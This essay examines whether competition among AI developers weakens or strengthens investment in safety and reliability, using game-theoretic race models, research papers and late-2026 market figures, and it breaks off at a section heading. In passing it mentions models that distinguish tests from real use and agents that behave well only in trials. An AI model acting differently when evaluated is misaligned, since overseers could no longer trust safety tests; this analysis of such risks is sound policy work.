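# Why competition can undermine investment in AI safety and reliability, and for which issues

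## How markets pay for safety, and what AI companies compete on

AI companies compete on what their models can do, on price, and on how soon they release the next model. One argument in AI governance holds that this competition leads them to spend too little on some kinds of safety and reliability. It may also push them to spend heavily on other kinds. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make the risks of AI more acute. In a race to the bottom, each firm cuts safety because its rivals do or may, and all of them end up with more risk than they would have chosen together. Amodei's admission carries some weight because he runs one of the competing companies, though he was also arguing for limits that would bind his rivals.

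Two failures show why the effect of competition might differ from one issue to the next. If an AI service goes down for three hours on a working day, every customer who relies on it knows within minutes. Some ask for their money back, and a few try a rival's product that afternoon. If the same company's filter against requests for malware quietly stops working, ordinary customers notice at most that the product refuses them a little less often, and the eventual victim may be a hospital that never bought any AI. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warned investors that attackers may get round its safeguards against misuse, that the safeguards may go out of date, and that someone may switch them off by accident.

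### Safety, reliability and security

Safety is how well an AI system avoids harming its users or anyone else. Reliability is the degree to which it behaves consistently, withstands small changes in what people ask of it, signals when it may fail, and fails without grave damage. Security is how hard it is for adversaries to attack the system, steal it or turn it to their own ends. Definitions of these terms vary. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), by three researchers then at OpenAI, treats reliability as part of safety and calls a system safe if it reliably works as intended.

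Safety, reliability and security are different properties, and a product can have one without the others. A model that writes a convincing phishing email every time it is asked is reliable but unsafe. A translation tool that translates the same menu differently each day is unreliable but does almost no harm. A company can protect its model from theft and still sell a chatbot that gets drug doses wrong. Improving one property can even worsen another. For example, a filter that blocks dangerous chemistry questions will also block some questions from chemistry students, making the product less reliable for them.

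The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. The malfunctions consist of reliability problems and loss of control over a system. A company could therefore perfect reliability, which its customers complain about most, and still leave most of these risks unaddressed.

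### Buyers, courts and regulators

Askell and colleagues write that a company's incentives to make a safe product come from market forces, liability law and regulation. Each depends on conditions that AI only partly meets.

Buyers discipline a company by leaving, paying less, or telling others. For this to work, the company has to know how safe its product is. Buyers also have to find out, either before they buy or from the harm the product later does, and they have to care enough to act. The company has to expect to stay in business long enough for their response to matter to it. The standard economic result is that firms invest the socially optimal amount in safety if markets work well and everyone has perfect information about expected harm. It is doubtful, however, that AI companies know how safe their products are. Anthropic told investors that it makes judgement calls about whether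 a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee it will recognise every capability it ought to restrict.

Reputation is a weaker incentive for safety when companies share it, as AI companies partly do. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares, that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's standing. If so, a careless firm bears only part of the damage from its carelessness, and careful firms bear some of the rest.

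Lawsuits can give AI developers a reason to prevent harm to people who never bought their product, since those people can still sue. But the victim has to know that an AI system was involved and have evidence that ties the harm to a particular developer. A judge has to hold the developer responsible, not only the person who typed the request, and the developer has to be able to pay. Once the damage exceeds a company's assets and insurance combined, further damage doesn't increase what the company pays, so it adds no incentive to invest in safety. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

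Even so, a coalition of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Optimists, including President Trump, cite civil or criminal liability as a reason to expect companies to make their products safe (Mills, 2026, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*). Their reasoning seems fair for harms of ordinary size that a victim can trace, but it is least convincing for the largest harms.

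Regulators can act before anything goes wrong, but they need a standard they can write down, a test that shows whether a model meets it, a penalty large enough to matter, and authority over every firm that sells in the market. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most risk management in AI was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some practices into law. Regulators who rely on testing before release face a further difficulty. The same researchers found that such tests had become harder to trust, because models now more often tell a test from real use.

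None of this assumes that companies care only about profit. Askell and colleagues analyse firms as if they did, but call this assumption a kind of worst case and say they do not find it plausible. People who work on a product usually do not want it to hurt anyone.

### Why safety work may not pay

Economists have names for the main reasons a company earns less from safety than the safety is worth. The first is **hidden quality**, a property that buyers cannot judge before they use a product and often cannot judge afterwards either. An airline passenger cannot assess the software that helps to fly the plane, and she learns very little from a smooth landing, since a flaw might show up once in a million flights. AI companies' precautions can be just as hard to see. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to improve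 security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its makers intend). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company ever saw the original date. A customer who wanted to reward the delay would have to take Anthropic's word for it. The company has started to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's, who might eventually confirm such things.

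**External harm** falls on people who neither made nor bought the product. Askell and colleagues cite a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault. Drivers have a strong interest in good brakes and will pay something for them, but pedestrians, who share that interest, take no part in the sale.

A **spillover**, by contrast, is a benefit that a firm's safety work brings to rivals or the public, who pay nothing for it. A shopkeeper who lights the pavement outside her door also makes the neighbouring shops safer. In AI, the clearest case is published research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, counts on other companies adopting safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and sees this as a way to improve safety across the industry. But a company that looked only at its own profit would see that adoption as a reason to do less of the research or keep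 it secret.

**First-mover advantage** is the lasting benefit a company gets from entering a market before its rivals. The first café in a new railway station gets the best corner, and commuters form the habit of going there. The second café can learn from what sold and what did not, and Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers often do better. Where being first is an advantage, each week of extra testing costs a company sales as well as wages.

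### The market in December 2026

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Google lead the field. Meta and SpaceX also train large models, and Chinese firms such as Moonshot release "open" models, which anyone can download and run.

OpenAI earns revenue from subscriptions, a new advertising business, and business tools such as its programming system Codex, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Surpasses $40B Revenue Run Rate*. Anthropic relies more on business customers. In mid-2025, most of its revenue came from companies that built its models into their own products, according to Amodei in Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). The buyer of a model is therefore often not its user, and the model may harm someone who is neither.

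The leading AI developers are close in capability. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives the best models of OpenAI and Anthropic the same capability score, 174. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that none of the paid offerings from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has stayed ahead for long and, citing the research institute Epoch AI, that open models trail closed ones by only about four months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be about twice as long if they could not follow the American developers' work. These lags measure different things, but all are short compared with the time it might take to solve a hard safety problem.

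Prices for AI models are falling fast. Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20 percent in September, after a fivefold cut by OpenAI in July. But customers will evidently still pay extra for some models. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August, while Anthropic collected nearly two thirds of the spending. These figures don't show whether safety is part of what customers are paying for.

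New models bring in most of the money. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the quarter before its prospectus came from models less than six months old. That figure partly reflects how often Anthropic releases models, since customers also move to whatever their existing supplier has just released. It therefore doesn't mean that a two-month delay would take away a third of a model's useful life. A delay hurts a company most when its rivals don't delay too.

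The sums at stake are very large:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Recent revenue, as an annual rate | about $81 billion (end of October 2026) | about $50 billion (September 2026) |
| Valuation | about $2 trillion at its first trade, November 2026 | $852 billion, before a planned listing in 2027 |

The figures for Anthropic come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) and The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). The figures for OpenAI come from Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*. The two companies calculate annual revenue differently, so the comparison is rough. Parekh's scoreboard still lists OpenAI at about $70 billion, which Business Today traces to a mistake by investors.

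But Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Many of these costs are fixed, so weak sales in a quarter hurt its finances. Anthropic is not desperate for money, though, because it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, nearly twice what it owes on these commitments in the coming year.

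Anthropic's prospectus is also unusually direct about the speed-safety trade-off, in which money, computing power or time spent on safety delays or weakens the product. Anthropic told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors that do not ..." Companies list every conceivable danger in such documents, partly to protect themselves in court, and the sentence doesn't indicate how large the effect would be. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi finds a stronger claim in the same filing, that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI speeds up its own research. Outside shareholders, at least, cannot force the company to hurry, because the founders control 50.1 percent of the vote and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors.

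### Too little safety, or less because of rivals?

People who say that competition undermines safety often conflate the claim that a company spends less on safety than would be best for everyone with the claim that it spends less than it would without rivals. Either claim can be true without the other, as a few invented numbers can illustrate.

Suppose a better misuse filter costs each of two identical companies $10 million, saves it $2 million in lawsuits, and spares outsiders $50 million in damage. No customer would switch suppliers because of the filter, so neither company buys it, and safety is too low. Competition is not the cause, because a monopolist would not buy the filter either.

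Competition can, however, discourage companies from spending two months on extra testing. Suppose the testing costs each of two competing companies 5 and saves it 12 in later trouble, but a company that tests while its rival does not loses 10 in sales to that rival. If both test, each gains 7. If only one tests, it ends up 3 worse off than if neither had, while the other gains 10. Each company is better off skipping the tests whatever its rival does, so both skip them and gain nothing. This is a collective action problem, in which each party's best individual choice leaves them all worse off than if they had cooperated.

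Competition can also raise safety. Suppose two companies can each spend 5 to prevent outages, which saves 3 in refunds, and that a company that does this alone also takes 6 in sales from the other. Both will prevent outages, and each will end up 2 worse off than if neither had. If they could make an agreement, they would agree to let the outages continue.

| Measure | If the two maximise joint profit | If they compete | Effect of rivalry |
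|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse filter | neither buys it | neither buys it | none |
| Extra testing | both test | neither tests | less safety |
| Fewer outages | neither invests | both invest | more reliability |

The first column shows what rivals would choose if they maximised their combined profit. This joint-profit benchmark isolates the effect of rivalry, but it is not a standard of good conduct, because companies that maximise joint profit will still ignore harm to the hospital and the pedestrian. The problems therefore need different remedies. An agreement between the companies would restore the extra testing, but it would not affect the filter and would make the outages worse.

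Askell and colleagues have the testing case in mind when they argue that competition leads AI companies to invest less in responsible development than they otherwise would. Amodei's plan also fits this case. Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own, but he wants limits on the pace of progress to bind the whole industry. Showing that competition causes the lower investment would require knowing what the same companies would do without it. Every frontier developer has rivals close behind, so some of the evidence has to come from economic models, experiments, and industries where the amount of competition has varied.

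## The case that rivalry makes firms trade safety for speed

In the testing example above, a company loses 10 in sales if it tests and its rival doesn't. Without that loss, both companies would test, so anyone making the case against competition has to explain where the loss comes from and why a careful company can't just accept it. Askell and colleagues offered an explanation in 2019 that holds even if every company would prefer a safer industry.

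### How one cut leads to the next

Safety work uses money, chips and engineers that a firm could use for something else. An engineer teaching a model to refuse requests for malware, for example, has less time to make it better at programming. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the chips used for safety experiments could instead serve customers or train the next model.

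A company that can move these resources freely will put them into safety only up to the point where the next dollar would earn more elsewhere. Askell and colleagues expect that even a company certain of being first would make the same calculation, and would invest as much in safety as customers, courts and regulators made worthwhile.

If a firm has rivals and earns more the higher it places among them, saving time becomes more valuable. Finishing a month sooner improves its chance of a higher place as well as bringing in revenue earlier. The return on safety spending stays the same, so the firm moves some money and staff from safety to speed.

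If one company drops a month of testing, its expected place in the race improves and its rivals' expected places get worse. Each rival can win back its place by dropping a month as well. Once they have all done so, the companies are in roughly the order they started in, but every product has had a month less testing. This can happen even if the companies don't see each other's cuts, as long as each expects the others to make them.

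According to Askell and colleagues, competing companies could keep cutting safety until winning is barely worthwhile. In an extreme case, a company might release a system it considers worse than no system at all, because it fears a rival's system more.

OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the same research for a wider public, gives two hypothetical cases. In one, a company has not properly tested its image recognition model in real conditions and knows that its tests don't cover everything the model can do, but releases it anyway for fear that a competitor will take the niche. In the other, a company sells drone software with a feature that explains the software's decisions. The company knows the explanations are misleading, but the failure rate satisfies the regulator, whose staff lack the expertise to spot the problem. The drone case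 is more worrying because the problem persists despite regulation.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players chose unsafe development more often when they had fallen behind or when their opponent had chosen it. This fits the argument that people respond to a rival's safety cuts by making their own. But the patterns came from exploratory analysis, not preregistered tests, and the game was short. Players also risked only their own winnings, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people act when they are risking someone else's safety.

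Askell and colleagues explicitly assume that safety work adds less to a company's speed than the other things it could spend on. Safety work may add some speed, but if it added as much as the alternatives, the company would have no reason to cut it. They also assume that the company has already cut anything more wasteful. A firm with a lavish events budget, for example, could speed up by cutting that instead of safety work.

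The most important assumption is "at least a moderate first mover advantage". Askell and colleagues explain that a leader could gain one by patenting its inventions or keeping them secret, making it hard for customers to switch, and getting scarce chips, data and researchers before anyone else. They do not show that AI has such an advantage, and they describe their work as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios. Even if the race never ends, companies have the same reason to hurry, provided that they are close together and nobody's lead is secure. A company far ahead of the rest has less to gain from cutting corners.

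### Why drug makers do not race to the bottom

Drug companies also benefit from getting to market early, yet they do not compete by cutting their safety work to nothing. This raises the question of why the argument would apply to AI companies but not to drug companies.

Askell and colleagues argue that companies in older industries pay for more of the damage their failures cause. Regulators, industry bodies, courts and customers have raised the minimum level of safety to one that most people accept. Drug companies may compete as hard as anyone, but they do so above that minimum. In AI, on this view, the minimum is lower, and each of the forces that might raise it is weaker.

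The first problem is that customers struggle to judge how safe a model is. Nobody can test every possible input to a large model, and researchers cannot fully explain its outputs, so buyers have no equivalent of drug trial results. Waiting to see which products cause harm is poor protection against irreversible harm.

Courts can do least about harm that is spread across many people, such as a gradual loss of trust in what they read online. Some of the harm may also fall on future generations, who cannot sue or switch to another company.

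Regulators would need to understand the technology in detail. AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so governments may compete to be lenient. Slow, reactive rules also work poorly for systems that act faster than people can. Askell and colleagues give the example of sudden market crashes caused by trading algorithms.

They add, more speculatively, that if AI progress came in a sudden leap, the company that made it might hold a system for cyber attack and defence ten years ahead of everyone else's. That company would then have little to fear from disappointed customers.

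This answer to the drug-maker objection is reasonable but incomplete. Askell and colleagues call it the most plausible explanation and concede there could be others. Perhaps building a big lead is not the best strategy in this kind of race, or perhaps some unidentified factor makes cutting safety unattractive. Either could also be true of AI, in which case the drug industry would be evidence against the argument.

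### Two firms, careful or hasty

An invented example shows how much the incentive to trade safety for speed depends on the firms' own losses from an accident. Two firms compete for a prize worth 100, and each decides once whether to be careful or hasty. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one is hasty, it wins 80 percent of the time. Only a hasty winner can have an accident, and the chance of one is 20 percent. An accident destroys the prize, and each firm loses a further amount, L.

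When a hasty firm races a careful one, the hasty firm wins 80 percent of the time and keeps the prize in 80 percent of those cases, so it expects 64 from the prize. It also causes an accident 16 percent of the time, and so loses 0.16L on average. The careful firm expects 20 from the prize and loses the same 0.16L from accidents it didn't cause.

| Situation | Chance of an accident | Expected payoff | Payoff if L = 30 |
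|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0% | 50 each | 50 each |
| Hasty firm, careful rival | 16% | 64 − 0.16L | 59.2 |
| Careful firm, hasty rival | 16% | 20 − 0.16L | 15.2 |
| Both hasty | 20% | 40 − 0.2L each | 34 each |

At L = 30, each firm does better by being hasty, whatever its rival does. It gets 59.2 instead of 50 against a careful rival, and 34 instead of 15.2 against a hasty one. Both firms are therefore hasty and get 34 each, although they would get 50 each if both were careful. A single owner of both firms would make them both careful, so by the joint-profit benchmark rivalry is responsible for all of the danger here.

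Raising L changes this, but slowly. Against a careful rival, haste is better when 64 − 0.16L is more than 50, or L is below 87.5. Against a hasty rival, it is better when 40 − 0.2L is more than 20 − 0.16L, or L is below 500. So haste dominates (it is best whatever the rival does) when L is below 87.5, and care dominates when L is above 500. Between 87.5 and 500, each firm does best by copying the other, so if both are careful or both are hasty, neither gains by changing alone.

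The upper threshold is so high because one firm's care reduces the risk only slightly when its rival is hasty. A firm that switches to care in that situation lowers the chance of an accident from 20 to 16 percent, but its own chance of winning falls from 50 to 20 percent. It gains from switching only if each firm's loss from an accident would be at least five times the prize.

In the middle range, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. Askell and colleagues treat care as rational when it has a higher expected value than haste, given how likely the firm thinks its rival is to be careful. With L = 100, a firm takes care only if it thinks its rival is at least about 89 percent likely to do so. With L = 200, 40 percent is enough. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, and Askell and colleagues consider it easier to solve than the Prisoner's Dilemma the firms face when L is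 below 87.5. In a Stag Hunt, it is enough for both firms to believe each other's promises to be careful, whereas in a Prisoner's Dilemma a firm that believes its rival's promise still gains by breaking its own.

L covers only the firms' own losses, so harm to outsiders, however large, does not change these thresholds. In some models, even the firms' own losses do not affect their decisions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the timing of release, includes the same catastrophe term in every player's payoff. The term cancels out, so the size of the catastrophe does not deter any player.

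### The race to the precipice

The example has only two firms and two choices. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) had already worked out a more general version in *Racing to the Precipice*, with any number of teams and any level of precaution. Askell and colleagues take the idea of a race to the bottom in AI from that paper.

Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The project then succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s. For example, a team with capability 0.9 that chooses safety of 0.5 scores 0.4. It loses to a less capable team, with capability 0.7, that chooses safety of 0.2 and scores 0.5. The winning team's project then has an 80 percent chance of ending in disaster.

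Each team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. "Enmity" suits hostile states better than companies, but Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, suggest that in a commercial setting it may be low simply because being first is not much of an advantage.

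Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The calculation is simplest when nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. All teams then choose the same s. Suppose one of the n teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount:

- Its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and each extra win is worth e × s more to it than a loss.
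- It also adds that amount of risk to the wins it would have had anyway, which come 1/n of the time.

The gain and the cost balance when s = μ/(e × n). If that comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

The formula shows why extra teams are dangerous. With ten teams, a team's precautions are wasted nine times out of ten, because it loses and nobody runs its system, yet it gains as much as before from cutting safety slightly. More enmity also lowers safety, since each extra win then matters more. A larger μ raises safety, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little from recklessness.

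Armstrong and colleagues solve the game again for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, complete safety costs a team as much in the race as the whole gap between the best and the worst possible team. Their formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
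|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More information increases the risk in every row, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut precautions. If all capabilities are public, the leader's level of safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e. If the leader took more care, the second team would gain by dropping its own precautions and overtaking it. A leader whose rival is equally capable therefore takes no precautions. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose best models have the same capability score, would be close to that position. However, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which models states instead of companies, finds that rivals compete less when they learn they are far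 apart in capability.

The rule about numbers also has an exception: more teams make the race safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

None of these percentages is a forecast, because nobody has measured μ or e for AI. The model also rests on assumptions that a sceptic would dispute: each unit of safety reduces speed by the same amount, there is one winner, and only the winner's precautions matter. Bova and colleagues add that the payoffs make a disaster equally bad for all firms, as it might be if governments responded by banning the technology. The model has no customers, so no team can win by earning people's trust.

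### More firms with the same resources

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model cannot decide how to spend a budget, which is a large part of running an AI company. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, models that decision. Its firms compete to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe (termed "doom" in the paper) but delays the firm's arrival at AGI.

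Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a more fragmented industry is more dangerous. To rule out extra money and chips as the cause, they hold the industry's total resources fixed and split them among more firms. The total that goes into speed still rises, so the increase comes entirely out of safety. The conditional risk, meaning the chance of catastrophe given that somebody reaches AGI, also rises. This increase is separate from the effect of a faster industry meeting the same danger sooner.

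Their stranger result is that firms race even when the expected payoff from achieving AGI is negative. The payoff goes from positive to negative once the number of firms exceeds a certain threshold.

The careful-or-hasty example shows how this can happen, although it is much cruder than their model and has no budgets in it. Treat the race as a lottery in which a careful firm holds one ticket and a hasty firm four, which gives the same 80 percent as before, and set L at 100. With two firms, both can be careful and stay that way. With three or more, haste dominates. When all n firms are hasty, each expects 80/n from the prize and loses 20 on average to accidents:

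| Hasty firms | Expected payoff to each |
|---|---|
| 3 | about 6.7 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 5 | −4 |

If one firm left the five-way race, the other four would still be hasty, and an accident would hurt the firm that left as much as the rest. It would lose 20 by leaving and only 4 by staying, so it stays. If all five had been careful, each would have expected to gain 20.

Dziuda gives much the same reason in an interview with her university's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026). A catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it is in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may ask for industry-wide rules because such rules would relieve the pressure on each of them. This would explain how someone like Amodei can warn about AI while building it and calling for binding limits. Another possible explanation is that a company believes it is more careful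 than its rivals and that the world is better off if it wins.

The effect of extra resources depends on the same cutoff. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also lower the conditional risk because developers can do more safety work while still racing, but when there are many, it raises that risk. A limit on computing power might therefore increase the conditional risk if only a few companies were competing.

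Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can benefit from credibly committing to go slower, because its rivals should then slow down too. Gan's model resembles theirs in other ways, but in his calibration rivals slow down only partially, and one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone.

Like the earlier models, this one assumes its important premises. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that being first to AGI is enormously valuable, that a catastrophe would affect every firm, and that speed and safety compete for the same resources. Safety work that also made a product better or quicker to build would weaken the result. As *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) points out, their firms choose only once, as do the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Real companies choose again with every AI model they build, and can watch what their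 rivals do in between. Askell and colleagues think one-off games make the problem look harder than it is, since companies that interact repeatedly can build trust and retaliate against anyone who breaks it.

The finding about the number of firms is less secure than the rest. A year earlier, one of the three, Polborn (2025), had published a model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* in which recklessness is greatest with two competitors and falls as more join. Every firm in the model ends up with a product to sell, and the least cautious product determines whether there is a catastrophe. A firm that is more careful than the most reckless one protects nobody and loses customers, so all of them end up equally reckless. But a firm considering more risk than its rivals has to weigh all of the extra danger against a small gain in its chance of winning, and that gain shrinks with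 more rivals because a small edge is less likely to decide who wins. The gain is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of firms, which is 0.25 for two firms and 0.16 for five.

In both models, a lone developer takes less risk than two rivals would. Adding a fifth company makes matters worse in only one of them, and a competition authority would need to know which result is correct before it could judge whether a merger of AI companies made catastrophe less likely.

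## The case that competition rewards safe and reliable products

People who expect competition to improve safety point to customers, whom Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out. Parents pay more for a child seat they believe is safer, and carmakers advertise their safety records. A company whose product hurts people loses sales to its rivals, and it loses more if their products are nearly as good. On this view, it is reassuring that the leading AI companies are so closely matched, because a monopolist's unhappy customers couldn't switch to a competitor.

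Much safety work also makes a model more useful. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones they prefer. Developers use it to stop models from producing abuse or dangerous instructions, but it also teaches models to do what the user asked. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Even a company that cared only about sales would therefore pay for this kind of training.

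The same reasoning may apply more strongly to AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. A business can tolerate a chatbot that occasionally invents a fact, but it won't give an agent control of its payroll if the agent might ignore instructions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, argued in 2023 that a company would have to solve alignment to win the race to AGI. He expected society, more than customers, to stop companies from deploying powerful systems they could not control.

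That would require experts to notice the danger, and governments to listen to them and have the power to block a release. It also does little about what happens before release, because a company that uses a new model only for its own research has no outside customers to satisfy. Customers can insist only on good behaviour they can observe, so an agent that behaves well in every trial will sell whether or not it is aligned.

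### The race to the top

Anthropic's leaders hope that competition can improve safety through a "race to the top". Dario Amodei describes this in a late 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, as Anthropic pushing other companies to do the right thing by setting an example. He says that Anthropic's work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, attracted recruits, but that the company lost this advantage when others set up their own interpretability teams, and it had to find something new. Jared Kaplan, another founder, has called for a race to the top on "safer AI, more ethical AI", according to City AM's *Anthropic founder calls for a ‘race to the top’ in AI safety*.

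Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, says in WIRED's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* that nobody asks for a less safe product. She likens Anthropic's openness about its models' failures to a carmaker publishing crash tests, and thinks the market partly regulates itself because a business has no reason to choose a rival that scores worse on safety. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* credits the company's focus on safety with helping it win large corporate customers. Safety may have helped, but many of these customers also buy Claude because it is good at programming, and we can't tell from sales figures alone how much each reason matters.

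Dario Amodei's own examples are mostly of a company doing safety work that the market did not reward. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he lists interpretability research that Anthropic funded despite fierce competition, and a delay of about six months to the first version of Claude, which he thinks had "real commercial consequences". His best example of a race to the top is Anthropic's safety framework, which ties stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. He says the other companies followed within months.

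Not all of them did. *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out that Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic, and that pressure to be safer is different from ensuring that nobody acts unsafely. The delay matters most for risks like the one in Polborn's model, where the least cautious company determines whether there is a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't appear to think setting an example is enough, either. Its *Core Views on AI Safety* warns that competitive races could lead companies or countries to deploy untrustworthy systems.

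### One provider and several competing firms

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, turns part of the optimistic case into mathematics. He imagines several travel agencies that use the same company's AI model to answer customers. The chatbot saves them money, but now and then it gives someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency pays for the mistake in fines or lost reputation. The companies move in this order:

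1. The provider of the model decides how much safety training to do, measured by the amount of data it collects.
2. The provider bargains with each agency over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The agencies compete for customers by choosing how much to sell.

At each step, the companies know what has already happened and anticipate what will follow. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

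a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the provider's data and k is the agency's own. The first term, a, is the cost that would remain even with perfect training. The second is the avoidable cost of accidents, which shrinks as the data grows. A larger b means that poor training costs more, and a larger β means that data reduces the cost faster. With β = 1, doubling the total halves the avoidable cost, so each further halving takes twice as much data as the last. The provider's data counts for less because it fits the agency's work less closely, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the discount. If ρ = 0.5, for example, 10,000 of the provider's data points are worth 100 of the agency's own.

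Each agency's target for the total amount of data is the point where one more data point would cost as much as it saves. If the provider's data falls short of that target, the agency makes up the difference. Otherwise it adds nothing.

Competition raises this target above the level that would maximise the industry's joint profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and sells more, partly by taking sales from other agencies. It counts those sales as a gain, although the industry gains nothing when a customer switches agencies. In Tsoy's formulas, cutting accident costs is worth (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) times as much to the agency as to the industry, where m is the number of agencies and γ, between 0 and 1, is how interchangeable their products are. With five agencies and γ = 0.8, that is about 3.7 times. If β = 1 as well, each agency's target is about 1.9 times the joint-profit level.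 The two companies in the earlier example that both paid to prevent outages were in the same position.

More competitors don't necessarily mean more safety, because each extra agency leaves the others with fewer sales, and an agency that sells less has fewer accidents to prevent. With the same values of γ and β, an agency with four rivals has a target about a fifth lower than an agency with one rival. Tsoy finds that total investment starts to rise with the number of agencies only when there are so many that the provider does all the safety training itself.

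The provider may collect too little data because it pays for the data before it negotiates the fees. By then the money is spent, so the two sides bargain only over how to split what each agency gains from having the model. Suppose the provider charges a subscription and gets half of that gain, and ρ is 0.5. While the agencies are still adding their own data, the provider collects only about a quarter of the amount that would maximise joint profit. The agencies would be better off if they all paid it to collect more, but each one negotiates alone, which Tsoy calls a collective action problem.

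The chatbots can still reach the agencies' safety target despite the provider's shortfall, as long as the agencies make up the difference. This wastes money, because each agency pays separately for training that the provider could have done once for all of them. The chatbots end up less safe only if the provider would otherwise have exceeded the agencies' target.

In this result, the competition that raises safety is between firms that use a model, such as travel agencies, so it is only weak evidence about providers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Tsoy's main analysis has only one provider, and when he sketches a market with several, their fees fall but investment in safety stays the same. He also excludes catastrophic risk and considers only smaller errors that become rarer at a predictable rate as the data grows. Finally, he assumes that extra safety data never delays a release or makes a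 model less useful, so his companies don't face the trade-off between speed and safety on which the opposing argument depends.

### When minimum safety rules backfire

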